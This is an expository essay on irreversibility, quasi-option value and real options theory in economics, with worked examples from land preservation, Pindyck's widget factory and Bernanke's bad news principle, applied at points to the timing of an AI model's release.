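# Irreversibility and quasi-option value as economic grounds for precaution

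## Deciding now or waiting to learn: the terms of the question

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use later information because one has not yet taken an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year. They were thinking of land, such as a valley or forest that people can build over this year or next but cannot restore afterwards. The same reasoning applies to other steps that someone can take now or later and that may be irreversible, such as releasing an AI model.

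Suppose a company has trained a new model and can either release it today or run six more months of tests and then decide. The tests so far look good, but they have not ruled out that the model could help a stranger break into a hospital's network. Releasing today gives the company six extra months of revenue and its customers six extra months of use. Waiting gives those up, but the company will know more when it decides. Whether it can withdraw the model after release depends on the form of the release. Users reach a hosted model through the developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

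A developer can guard against harm in two ways. Ex-ante assurance means assembling evidence and argument, before release, that a system is safe enough to release. Detect and revert means releasing the system, watching for harm, and withdrawing or changing it when harm appears. A developer can do some of each, but effort put into one is unavailable for the other. It seems obvious that a developer who cannot revert should put more into assurance, but it is harder to say how much more, and whether the developer should also wait.

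### The usual calculation

In standard cost-benefit analysis, the analyst finds an uncertain project's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The analyst also discounts later amounts, so at a rate of 10% a year, 110 next year counts as 100 today. The net present value (NPV) of acting now rather than never is the project's expected discounted benefits minus its costs. The usual rule is to go ahead if the NPV is positive.

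Choosing between "now" and "never" leaves out the option of acting later, which is often available. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that when a step is irreversible, postponing it can be the best choice even if its expected NPV is positive. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives a small example. A project, such as a dam or a technical innovation, costs 500 to start and brings in 200 at once. It then either succeeds, with a further net return of 1,000 next year, or fails and only covers its running costs. The two outcomes are equally likely and the discount rate is 10%. Starting now has an NPV of about 155, so the usual rule favours starting. If the owner can instead wait a year, learn the outcome, and pay the 500 only if the news is good, that plan is worth about 227 today, which makes waiting the better choice.

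The arithmetic is simple, but analysts missed this for a long time. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) remarked that generations of analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with a single expected value. This amounts to making next year's decision today, with today's knowledge.

### Three ingredients

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, bases the case for waiting on the combination of uncertainty, irreversibility, and the prospect of learning more. Removing each in turn from Treich's project and redoing the calculation shows that all three are necessary.

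The owner gains nothing by waiting if they know from the start how the project will turn out. If it will succeed, starting now is worth about 609 and starting next year about 455, so delay loses money. If it will fail, it isn't worth starting at any date.

If the uncertainty is restored but the owner can recover the 500 next year, starting now and pulling out on bad news is worth about 382, well above the 227 from waiting. The owner collects the first year's return and can still act on the news. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, states the general point that the prospect of better information need not enter the analysis if one can later reverse the decision completely and without cost.

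If the sunk cost and the uncertainty are restored but no news arrives, the owner faces the same even odds a year later. Starting then has an expected value of zero, so it would have been better to start at once. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance in general, that delay improves a decision if further information can reduce the ignorance and gains nothing otherwise.

Fisher observed that learning and the freedom to act on it are each valuable only with the other. An option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker will know more later and will still be free to use that knowledge. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains this in terms of flexibility: people in a position that is hard to leave are less willing to respond when their beliefs change, so much of what they learn goes unused.

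The news must also be able to change the decision. If even a flop returned 600 in Treich's example, the owner would start next year whatever the news, so finding out first would add nothing. For the company with its finished model, six months of testing are worth waiting for only if some possible result would lead it to hold the model back, repair it, or release it in another form.

Even when all three ingredients are present, waiting is better only if what one learns is worth more than the delay costs. If the project's first-year return were 300 instead of 200, starting now would be worth about 255, more than the 227 from waiting.

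All of this assumes that information arrives without the decision maker doing anything to get it. Mäler explicitly sets aside cases in which people can obtain information by investing in a search for it, and in Graham-Tomasi's model what the decision maker learns does not depend on what she does. Learning is independent when the information arrives through time or research whether or not anyone takes the step, as with a laboratory test of an AI model. Dependent learning happens only, or mainly, because someone takes the step, as when a developer discovers what millions of users do with the model. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because waiting does not produce dependent learning.

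### What exactly is irreversible

An irreversible decision removes later options, or can be undone only in part or at a cost. Few cases are absolute. In the OECD's example, farmers clear a primary forest, and a secondary forest may grow back that looks much the same but has different ecological features. Graham-Tomasi reports a definition that allows for such degrees, in which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given outlay, the decision maker can move from it to a larger set of new positions. Perfect irreversibility is then the extreme case, in which nothing the decision maker does will alter the course of events.

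An irreversible decision is different from an irreversible harm, and either can occur without the other. A company may withdraw a hosted model within an hour of the first complaint, but if someone has used that hour to steal patient records, withdrawing the model does not undo the theft. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but if it gives bad tax advice, the people who followed the advice can mostly correct their returns.

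The economic argument for waiting is that acting now can remove choices one would want to have when new information arrives. Permanent harm is separate from this argument. A careful analyst would count it as a large loss with some probability, even if nobody expected to learn anything. Permanent harm does, however, limit what a developer can achieve by detecting problems after release and reverting. Withdrawing a model prevents only future harm, so a hosted release is perhaps best thought of as a long series of small irreversible steps, after each of which the developer can stop.

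Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, note that in most earlier models, today's decision affects later welfare only by narrowing later choices. They thought many real hazards were different. With asbestos or carbon dioxide, the damage depends on accumulated exposure, so a society that consumes a lot early must cut back harder later, even if every option remains formally open.

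Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD describes two irreversibilities in climate policy: the warming, and the money spent to prevent it, which cannot be recovered if the danger proves small. Considering only one of them makes the decision look easier than it is.

### An older "option value"

Economists had already been using the phrase "option value" in a different sense for a decade before 1974. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace it to a 1964 article by Burton Weisbrod. Weisbrod imagined a private owner of a park with a unique attraction, such as Sequoia National Park. Entrance fees might not cover the costs, even if the owner charged each visitor the most they would pay. People who might want to visit some day would also pay something to keep the park open, but the owner has no way to collect it. Closing the park could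 therefore be a mistake for society even though it makes sense for the owner.

Later writers made this precise. Suppose a woman sees an even chance that she will one day want to visit, in which case the visit would be worth 100 to her beyond the fee. Her expected benefit, or expected consumer's surplus, is 50. If she would pay 60 today for guaranteed access, the extra 10 is the option value. It resembles an insurance premium and comes from risk aversion, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. It is zero for someone indifferent to risk.

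Option value can be positive or negative even for someone who dislikes risk, as Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972. Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman had argued a year earlier that it is always positive for such a person. But buying the option is itself a gamble, because the woman loses her 60 if she never goes. Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced the disagreement to two assumptions in the earlier argument. The person has the same income however the future turns out, and she is equally well off whether or not she turns out to want the good, so long as it is available. Anderson thought these assumptions were stronger than most analysts would wish to accept. A separate doubt was whether governments should count risk aversion at all, since, as Reiling and Anderson note, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind had shown in 1970 that the cost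 of bearing a risk nearly vanishes when very many people share it.

Fisher describes the older concept as essentially static, tied to risk aversion and of uncertain sign. Quasi-option value is dynamic, does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative, because a decision maker who receives news is free to ignore it. The owner in Treich's example is risk-neutral, caring only about average outcomes, and still does better to wait.

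Quasi-option value is never negative, but that alone does not justify waiting. Traeger defines it as the value of postponing with the prospect of news minus the value of postponing without it. For Treich's project those values are 227 and zero, so the quasi-option value is 227, which the owner must still compare with the 155 from starting now. The OECD warns against counting quasi-option value as another part of a forest's value, alongside timber and wildlife. It corrects an analysis of the decision that left out the possibility of deciding later.

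### From a principle to a calculation

Governments came to precaution separately from the economic argument. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" are not to treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This is the best-known wording of the precautionary principle. It applies more widely than quasi-option value because it covers damage that is serious but reversible.

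The wording rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify how much a government should spend, or for how long. Gollier and colleagues called the principle "devoid of practical content", though they found its main message clear. This lack of guidance matters because either side of a debate can appeal to future knowledge. Opponents of emission controls have often argued that climate science is advancing quickly and that it would be wiser to wait until it has advanced further. Supporters reply that warming will continue in the meantime. Both arguments involve uncertainty, irreversibility and learning, and the principle alone provides no way to weigh them against each other.

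Economists asked whether precaution would follow from assumptions they already accepted. Gollier and colleagues used expected utility, which averages over outcomes according to how much they matter to people, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. They compared two economies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects science to reveal more about it. If the economy that expects to learn should do at least as much prevention now as the other, the precautionary principle has some support. The test is demanding, and its result depends on conditions that the Rio wording does not mention.

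A derived principle also limits how long the prospect of learning can justify waiting. Treich defines a precautionary measure as a prudent and temporary decision that manages a present lack of knowledge and remains open to revision. His example of precaution that came too late is the ozone layer. Scientists had grounds in 1974 to suspect that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. But the same definition counts against permanent restraint in the name of learning, because this reason for waiting disappears once there is nothing more to find out.

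The case for waiting is that if the company releases its finished model and cannot take it back, it loses the chance to act on what the next six months of testing would show. Those who favour release reply that the most important facts about a model emerge only when people use it, so the company would learn little of importance by waiting. Others object that rules and habits of restraint are also hard to undo, so holding back gives up some option value too, and this loss should be counted against it.

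## The case for waiting: what Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved in 1974

The case for waiting goes back to a proof about land in Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated probabilistic damage as certain, and asked what changes when a project's environmental harm is uncertain. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty lowers the project's net benefits, which will generally justify some restriction on it. The proof needs only two periods, and Fisher's later version takes a few lines.

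### The two-period model

A planner has a tract of wild land that she can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so there are three possible histories: she preserves the land in both periods, develops it in the second, or develops it in the first.

She knows what each choice yields in the first period. Its yield in the second depends on something she doesn't know yet, such as whether a plant on the tract has a medical use. She will find out at the start of the second period, and the learning is independent of her first-period choice.

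P₁ and D₁ are the first-period benefits of preserving and developing, and P₂ and D₂ are the uncertain second-period benefits, all in today's money. E[ ] is an expected value, and max( ) is the larger of two numbers.

If she develops now, she has no decision left to make, and the plan is worth

D₁ + E[D₂].

This is the same whether or not news arrives, because she could do nothing with it.

If she preserves now and expects to learn, she will see the actual values of P₂ and D₂ and take the larger. Preserving is then worth

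P₁ + E[max(P₂, D₂)].

If she preserves now and expects no news, she will have to choose between the two averages later, just as she would today. Preserving is then worth only

P₁ + max(E[P₂], E[D₂]).

An analyst who replaces each uncertain benefit with its expected value, a habit Fisher admitted to, gets this last figure even when new information is coming.

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of preserving. P₁ cancels, which leaves

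QOV = E[max(P₂, D₂)] − max(E[P₂], E[D₂]).

The two terms differ only in the order of operations. The planner who expects to learn picks the better use in each possible future and then averages the resulting values, while the other planner averages each use's value across the futures and then picks the better use.

Suppose that development will certainly be worth 40 in the second period, while preservation will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Without news about which it will be, the planner preserves the land, because the expected value of 50 exceeds 40. With news, she preserves the land if that is worth 100 and develops it for 40 otherwise, which averages 70, so the quasi-option value is 20.

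If development yields 15 in the first period and preservation yields nothing, developing at once is worth 55 over both periods. That is more than the 50 she would expect from preserving without news, but less than the 70 she can expect with it.

### Why the difference is never negative

The prospect of news cannot make preserving worth less, because the planner can always ignore the news. Fisher derives this formally from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average input. A function is convex if its graph never bends downwards.

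In the example, the function is "the larger of P₂ and 40". Its graph is flat at 40 until P₂ reaches 40, then rises one for one with P₂. A straight line from the graph's height of 40 at P₂ = 0 to its height of 100 at P₂ = 100 has a height of 70 at the average P₂ of 50. The graph itself has a height of 50 there. The gap of 20 is the quasi-option value.

If preservation were worth either 45 or 55, the planner would preserve the land in either case. Both points would lie on the climbing part of the graph, and there would be no gap. If preservation were worth either 150 or minus 50, the average would still be 50, but the gap would grow to 45. For this reason, Mäler and Fisher, in their handbook chapter, expect larger option values where the possible outcomes lie far apart.

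Learning raises the value of preserving but does not change the value of developing. The prospect of learning can therefore switch the best first move from developing to preserving, as it did above, but never the reverse. This central result is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice. Arrow and Fisher assumed that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best plan was always to develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing once the planner can develop any fraction of the land.

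The derivation only averages sums of money, so it does not depend on risk aversion. Ha-Duong (1998) states the historical result in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*: a cost-benefit analysis that omits the value of information is biased against preservation, whatever one's attitude to risk.

### Pay one, receive two or nothing

Traeger gives what may be the simplest example in which waiting is better than starting now. A project, such as a new technology that might work or fail, costs 1 and produces benefits worth either 2 or 0, with equal odds. Starting now returns 1 on average, so the NPV is zero and the usual rule gives no reason to choose either starting or rejecting the project.

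If the owner waits one period, she learns which case she is in. If the news is good, she pays 1 and receives 2, a net gain of 1, and if it is bad, she stays out. The gain comes a period later, so she multiplies it by the discount factor, the value today of one unit next period. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the factor is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The chance of good news is one half, so waiting is worth half the discount factor, or about 0.45.

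If she waited and learned nothing, she would face the same even gamble with the same expected gain of zero. All of the 0.45 is therefore quasi-option value, and since starting now is worth nothing on average, she should wait.

Traeger then considers a project that pays only 1.5 if it succeeds. It loses 0.25 on average, so an analyst choosing between starting now and never starting would drop it. An owner who can wait should keep the plans, because the chance to start after good news is worth about 0.23.

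With a success worth 4, the NPV of starting now is 1, and the quasi-option value is again 0.45. A postponed project with an average gain of 1 is worth 0.91 even if no news arrives, which Traeger calls the simple option value. His rule is that the owner should act now only if the NPV exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. That sum is 1.36, so she should still wait, even though the NPV exceeds the quasi-option value alone.

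She should start at once if the discount factor is below two thirds, which corresponds to a discount rate above 50% a year. In that case, the expected loss from postponing a good project is greater than the expected gain from avoiding a bad one.

### A shadow tax on acting early

Arrow and Fisher presented quasi-option value as a correction to the ordinary calculation. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that a planner who decides by expected values and ignores the prospect of learning more later can keep her method if someone adds the quasi-option value to the cost of developing now. This addition is a shadow tax, which enters the calculation but which nobody pays.

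In the land example, the planner who ignored news valued developing at 55 and preserving at 50. A shadow tax of 20 lowers the value of developing to 35, so she preserves. Preserving is now worth 15 more than developing, the same margin that a planner who anticipated the news would have found, with preserving at 70 and developing at 55.

The tax has a practical drawback, because anyone calculating the 20 must first work out what the planner would do on each piece of news, and by then they already know the right decision. The economist Myrick Freeman made this point in 1984, calling quasi-option value a product of a well-structured analysis and not an input to it, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed. So a regulator could not look up a standard surcharge for irreversible projects and apply it to each new case.

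Claude Henry reached the result through a different approach. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He described the problem by its information structure, meaning what the planners might learn before their later choices. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect.

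Arrow and Fisher's version gives the size of the correction, while Henry's predicts that people who expect more information will behave differently from people who expect less. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this prediction in a laboratory with student subjects in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*. Each subject first chose a portfolio, which determined how much freedom they would have in a later investment decision. The experimenters varied how much information subjects could expect between the two choices. As Henry's theory predicts, subjects who could expect more information initially took positions that were easier to reverse.

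The theory assumes that people maximise expected utility, but subjects in experiments often don't. In a companion paper in French, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) tested the effect without assuming any particular rule of behaviour. The prediction held again, and they concluded that the effect is compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility.

The subjects were students with a small, well-defined problem, so the results are weak evidence about ministries or companies. They do suggest that the reasoning comes fairly naturally to people who can see that they will get new information and have a later choice. A table of expected costs and benefits shows neither, which may be partly why professional analysts overlooked the point for so long.

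### What news is worth to someone who has waited

Under the shadow tax, quasi-option value is a cost of acting. Hanemann interpreted it as the value of information given that the decision maker has not yet acted.

Decision theorists already had a "value of information", the most that someone should pay for news before making a choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show how it differs from quasi-option value. The value of information compares the best the planner can do with news to the best she can do without it, when she is free to develop at once in either case. Quasi-option value is the same comparison made after she has preserved the land, even if preserving it was a mistake.

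The quasi-option value is never smaller than the ordinary value of information. The two are equal if the decision-maker would preserve the land with or without the prospect of news. If she would develop at once in either case, the value of information is zero, but the quasi-option value may still be positive. If the prospect of news changes her first move, both are positive and the quasi-option value is larger.

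In Traeger's project with a success worth 4, the prospect of news changes the owner's first move. She would start now and expect 1 if no news were coming, but wait and expect 1.36 if it were. The news is therefore worth 0.36 to her, although the quasi-option value is 0.45. If she had to commission a study to get the news, she should pay at most 0.36 for it. Likewise, a developer should spend no more on tests before a release than they add to the value of the best plan without them, which may be to release at once.

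Fisher and Hanemann also tried to put figures on a real case. In the 1970s a search in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote range in the Mexican state of Jalisco, turned up a wild relative of maize that grows back every year without replanting. Clearing the area first would have destroyed it. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) had estimated that a successful cross with ordinary maize could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ground preparation, a figure they called highly conjectural.

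Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving such a tract would bring any benefit of this kind, up to about $6.8 billion. They gave development a nine-in-ten chance of some benefit, up to $7 billion. Development's average benefit in the second period was much higher, at $3.1 billion against less than $0.8 billion for preservation. The option value was still $328 million, because in some possible futures the maize would be worth more than whatever had replaced it.

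A planner who relied on the averages would develop at once for any first-period advantage, while Fisher and Hanemann's planner would require one of more than $328 million. The probabilities are guesses, and the example mainly shows that an option can be worth a good deal even when its owner will probably never use it.

Mäler's chapter reports a later study of Khao Yai National Park in central Thailand by Heidi Albers, Fisher and Hanemann. They divided the area into four plots and considered three uses for each: preservation, light use such as small-scale farming, and permanent development for agriculture and eucalyptus plantations. The plan covered three twelve-year periods. The main uncertainty was how much preservation would be worth later. It would be worth a lot if the park kept a viable population of Asian elephants, and much less if tourism fell away.

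Planning by expected values and planning that allowed for future information led to the same use for three of the four plots. On the fourth, an inner plot that was still wild, the first method favoured development and the second favoured preservation. Developing it would have halved the local parkland. Yet the option value was only 1.6% of the total value of the land. A correction that small can change the decision only when the alternatives are nearly equal in value.

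If we interpret quasi-option value as a value of information, we can also extend the 1974 result to steps that are only partly irreversible. Ha-Duong defines quasi-option value as the value of future information to someone who has held back, minus its value to someone who has gone ahead. In Arrow and Fisher's model the second value is zero, because a planner who has developed the land cannot use the information. If she could undo part of the development, the information would be worth something to her even after developing the land, and she would have less reason to wait.

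Suppose that the owner in Traeger's first example can start now and recover half of her outlay next period if the project fails. Starting now is then worth about 0.23 instead of zero, and the advantage of waiting falls from 0.45 to 0.23. If she can recover nine tenths, it falls to about 0.05. In this example, the advantage of waiting shrinks in proportion to the share of the loss that she can recover.

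By the same reasoning, the company with a finished AI model gains less by waiting for its test results if it plans to host the model than if it plans to release the weights. The difference depends on how much of the harm the company could prevent by withdrawing the hosted model.

### Freeman's objection

Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that one then weighs those benefits against the costs in the usual way. Their argument therefore allows some irreversible steps. In the land example, if developing had brought 35 in the first period instead of 15, it would have been worth 75 in total. The planner should then have developed at once, even though the quasi-option value was still 20.

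Freeman went further in 1984 and argued that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives independently of development. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann rebuilt his model to find the source of the disagreement. In the model, preserving the land yields nothing in either period, while developing it yields a known benefit in the first period and either a gain or a loss in the second.

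Suppose developing now brings a first-period benefit of 30, followed by either a gain of 100 or a loss of 40 in the second period, with equal odds. Developing now is worth 60 on average, 30 from each period. A planner who preserves at first and then learns which result to expect will develop only if it is the gain, so this option is worth 50 on average. If the planner preserves but learns nothing, developing in the second period is still worthwhile because the average result is positive, and the expected value is 30.

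The quasi-option value is 50 minus 30, or 20. The net benefit of preserving is 50 minus 60, or minus 10. According to Fisher and Hanemann, Freeman had calculated the net benefit of preserving but called it quasi-option value. The net benefit can be negative, as it is here, so the planner should develop now. If she had ignored the prospect of learning, she would have put the net benefit at minus 30. Ignoring that prospect always understates the net benefit of preserving by exactly the quasi-option value, whether or not this changes the decision.

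In this model the quasi-option value of 20 is the loss of 40 multiplied by its probability of one half, which is the expected loss the planner can avoid by waiting for the news. The possible gain of 100 does not affect this value, because a planner who waits will still collect it if the news is good. She gives up only the 30 from the first period by waiting. So she should develop now if the first-period benefit exceeds the expected loss that waiting would avoid, however large the eventual gain may be.

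In Freeman's model, a delay loses only the benefits of the first period, so the total long-run benefits that opponents of delay often cite are irrelevant to the timing. The company with its finished model would therefore weigh only six months of revenue and use against the expected harm that the tests could help it avoid. This conclusion depends on the later benefits being just as large after the delay, which a company could not assume if it expected a rival to take its customers in the meantime.

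If the loss were 140 instead of 40, development would have a negative expected value, and a planner without news would not develop in the second period. The quasi-option value would then be 50, the gain of 100 multiplied by its probability, because the news would let her develop if she learned that it was worthwhile.

Freeman also argued that if the planner can learn how development will turn out only by developing some of the land, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for starting. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this but thought such cases were uncommon among the decisions they had in mind, because the uncertainty was mostly about the value of what development would destroy, and biologists can study a plant without clearing the land around it.

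## The case for waiting as the price of an option: real options theory

Arrow, Fisher and Henry had public land in mind. A few years later, economists studying business investment met the same problem in decisions about factories and mines, and borrowed a method from finance to price the freedom to wait. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly real-world step later. The name comes from the call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it and gain the difference; otherwise, she lets the option lapse and loses only what she paid for it.

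Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm that could build a factory but has not yet done so is in much the same position as someone who holds an option to buy a share. The cost of building is the exercise price, and the factory takes the place of the share. The firm may owe its opportunity to a patent, land, or skills that other firms lack. Once it builds, it can no longer decline to build if market conditions worsen. Pindyck says that investing "kills" the option, and he counts the option's value as part of the cost of the investment.

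### A widget factory

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs 800 and will make one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to either 150 or 50, with equal odds, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it collects 100 at once and an average of 100 in every later year. That stream is worth 1,100, so the NPV is 300 and, under the usual rule, the firm should build. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen. The factory will then be worth 1,650, a gain of 850 over its cost. The firm has a one-in-two chance of that gain and must wait a year for it, so waiting is worth 386 today, 86 more than building now.

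The same comparison can be expressed as a sum of costs. A firm that builds now pays 800 and gives up an option worth 386, for a total cost of 1,186, to get a factory worth 1,100.

If the factory cost less than 642, the firm should build at once, because a year's lost revenue would outweigh the value of the option. At a cost of 800, it should wait unless the chance of a price rise is above 88%. Selling widgets in advance at today's price would not change the decision, because the factory would then be worth 300 more than its cost whatever happened to the price, and waiting is worth 386. The firm waits to keep the freedom not to build, which insurance against a price fall does not provide.

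Averaging two outcomes gave an option value of 386. Option pricing gives the same value by constructing a position with no risk. Suppose the firm holds its option and also borrows 8.5 widgets, sells them today, and must buy them back next year. If the price rises, the option is worth 850 and the widgets cost 1,275 to buy back, so the firm owes a net 425. If the price falls, the option is worthless and the widgets cost 425. The firm owes 425 either way, so the position must earn the riskless 10%. After the firm pays 85 to borrow the widgets, the position earns that return only if the option is worth 386 today.

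This method requires a market in widgets, or in something whose price moves with theirs, but not an estimate of how much investors dislike risk.

### The threshold formula

In the widget example, the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, considered a project whose value keeps changing and whose owner can wait indefinitely. Their first example is a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would damage the park irreparably, but the government can reverse a decision to defer construction. They concluded that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin, and they calculated that margin.

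Let I be the cost of the project, and V the present value of its benefits if the owner starts today. V follows a random walk in percentage terms, known as geometric Brownian motion: it grows at a steady average rate, and random shocks push it above or below that path. The owner always knows the current V but not where it will go next. She should start when V first reaches

V* = β/(β − 1) × I,

where, in Pindyck's version,

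β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The formula has three inputs:

- r is the riskless interest rate.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.
- δ is the payout rate, the yearly return that the owner gives up by holding the option instead of the project, as a share of V. For an apartment building it is the net rent. Formally, it is the total return that investors require minus the expected growth rate of V.

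β measures how strongly the value of the option responds to the value of the project. While the owner waits, the option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant, so a 1% rise in V raises the option's value by about β%. The no-risk argument from the widget example determines β. It requires that ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0, and the formula above is the positive solution.

Two conditions then give the threshold. At V*, the option must be worth what the owner gets by using it, so aV*^β = V* − I. A small rise in V at that point must also add as much to the option's value as to the project's, since otherwise the owner could do better by starting slightly earlier or later. That gives βaV*^(β−1) = 1, or aV*^β = V*/β. Setting the two expressions for aV*^β equal gives V* − I = V*/β, which rearranges to the rule.

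Pindyck's base case has an interest rate r and a payout rate δ of 4%, and a volatility σ of 20%. Then r − δ = 0 and 2r/σ² = 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2 and V* = 2I. The owner should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is worth only its cost, and its NPV is therefore zero, the option to start later is still worth a quarter of the cost.

Other inputs give quite different hurdles. In the table, the interest rate is 4% throughout.

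| Payout rate δ | Volatility σ | β | Required ratio of value to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 20% | 24.08 | 1.04 |

More volatility makes the opportunity more valuable and the owner slower to use it. Pindyck thought this explained the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen and seemed harder to predict, and the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

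A higher payout rate makes waiting more expensive and lowers the hurdle. If the payout rate were zero, the owner would never start, and if it were very large, she would follow the usual NPV rule. The last row would suit a product that ages quickly, such as an AI model whose commercial value halves every year and a half. Its developer would need a margin of only 4%, or 38% if the volatility were 60%. The "worth twice its cost" result therefore applies to slow-moving assets such as buildings and mines, and is not a general allowance for irreversibility.

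McDonald and Siegel also allowed for a sudden loss of the whole opportunity, such as when another firm brings out a better version of an innovator's product. In the base case, a 10% yearly risk of such a loss would lower the hurdle from 2 to about 1.46.

### Why only bad news matters

Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had already given a simpler account of why the owner waits in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). He showed that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

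The widget factory illustrates the rule. If the firm builds now and the price falls, it will have paid 800 for a factory worth 550 next year. That mistake costs 227 in today's money and has a probability of one half, so the expected loss is about 114. By waiting, the firm loses 100 in revenue but saves 73 by paying for the factory a year later, so delay costs about 27. Apart from rounding, the difference between the two costs is the 86 by which waiting was better.

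The higher price of 150 does not appear in this calculation. If the price could rise to 300 instead, building now would be worth 1,050 and waiting would be worth 1,136, still a gap of 86. The size of the possible rise does not affect the timing because the firm will own the factory in the good years whether it builds now or next year. But if the price could fall only to 70 instead of 50, the firm should build at once.

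This is the "bad news principle", which Bernanke stated in the 1983 published version of his article. The same asymmetry appeared in Freeman's land example, where the planner could ignore the possible gain. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extended the principle to profits that rise and fall over many periods. A government could therefore cap a firm's profits in very good years without changing the profit level at which the firm chooses to enter, even though the cap makes the project less valuable.

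A large NPV is therefore a poor guide to timing. Bernanke noted that one can easily construct cases where a firm should start a project with a small NPV at once and postpone one with an enormous NPV. His interest was in business cycles. When energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last, firms cannot tell whether to buy machines that save energy or machines that use it. Investment can collapse while they wait for the cartel's prospects to become clearer, even though either kind of machine may look better than holding cash.

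### How the two option values relate

By the mid-1990s economists used the term "option value" for two quantities. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the value of the best plan for a firm that can invest now or later with the value of the best plan for a firm that must invest now or never. The difference, here called the real-option value, is 86 for the widget factory (386 minus 300).

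Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without it. A firm that waited and learned nothing would build next year anyway, which is worth 273 today. Waiting with news is worth 386, so the quasi-option value is 386 minus 273, or about 114, the same as Bernanke's expected mistake. Subtracting the cost of delay from the quasi-option value gives the real-option value.

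Fisher argued in 1997 that the two values were formally equivalent. He hoped this would let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options. He wrote the land problem in Dixit and Pindyck's notation, took the difference between their two plans, and cancelled the first-period terms. Cancelling them is valid only if the planner would preserve the land at first even when she expected no news. The firm with the widget factory would build at once if it expected no news, so its first-period terms do not cancel.

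In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) pointed out the flaws in the proof. They split the real-option value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delay when no news arrives. For the widget factory, the postponement value is 273 − 300 = −27. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) replied that Mensink and Requate had left out the case in which the decision maker would wait even without news, and that the two option values can be equal in that case. Fisher conceded in 2005 that they are equal only in special cases.

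Traeger gave a relation that covers every case, using his simple option value for the chance to act later without news. His formula amounts to

real-option value = QOV + simple option value − NPV,

with two provisos. A negative NPV counts as zero, and so does a negative result. For the widget factory, this gives 114 plus 273 minus 300, which is again 86 after rounding.

The difference matters for Traeger's project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing. Waiting is better than starting now only if the discount factor exceeds two thirds. If the factor is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9 and starting now is worth 1, so the real-option value is zero. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, and an owner who waited because it was positive would lose 0.1.

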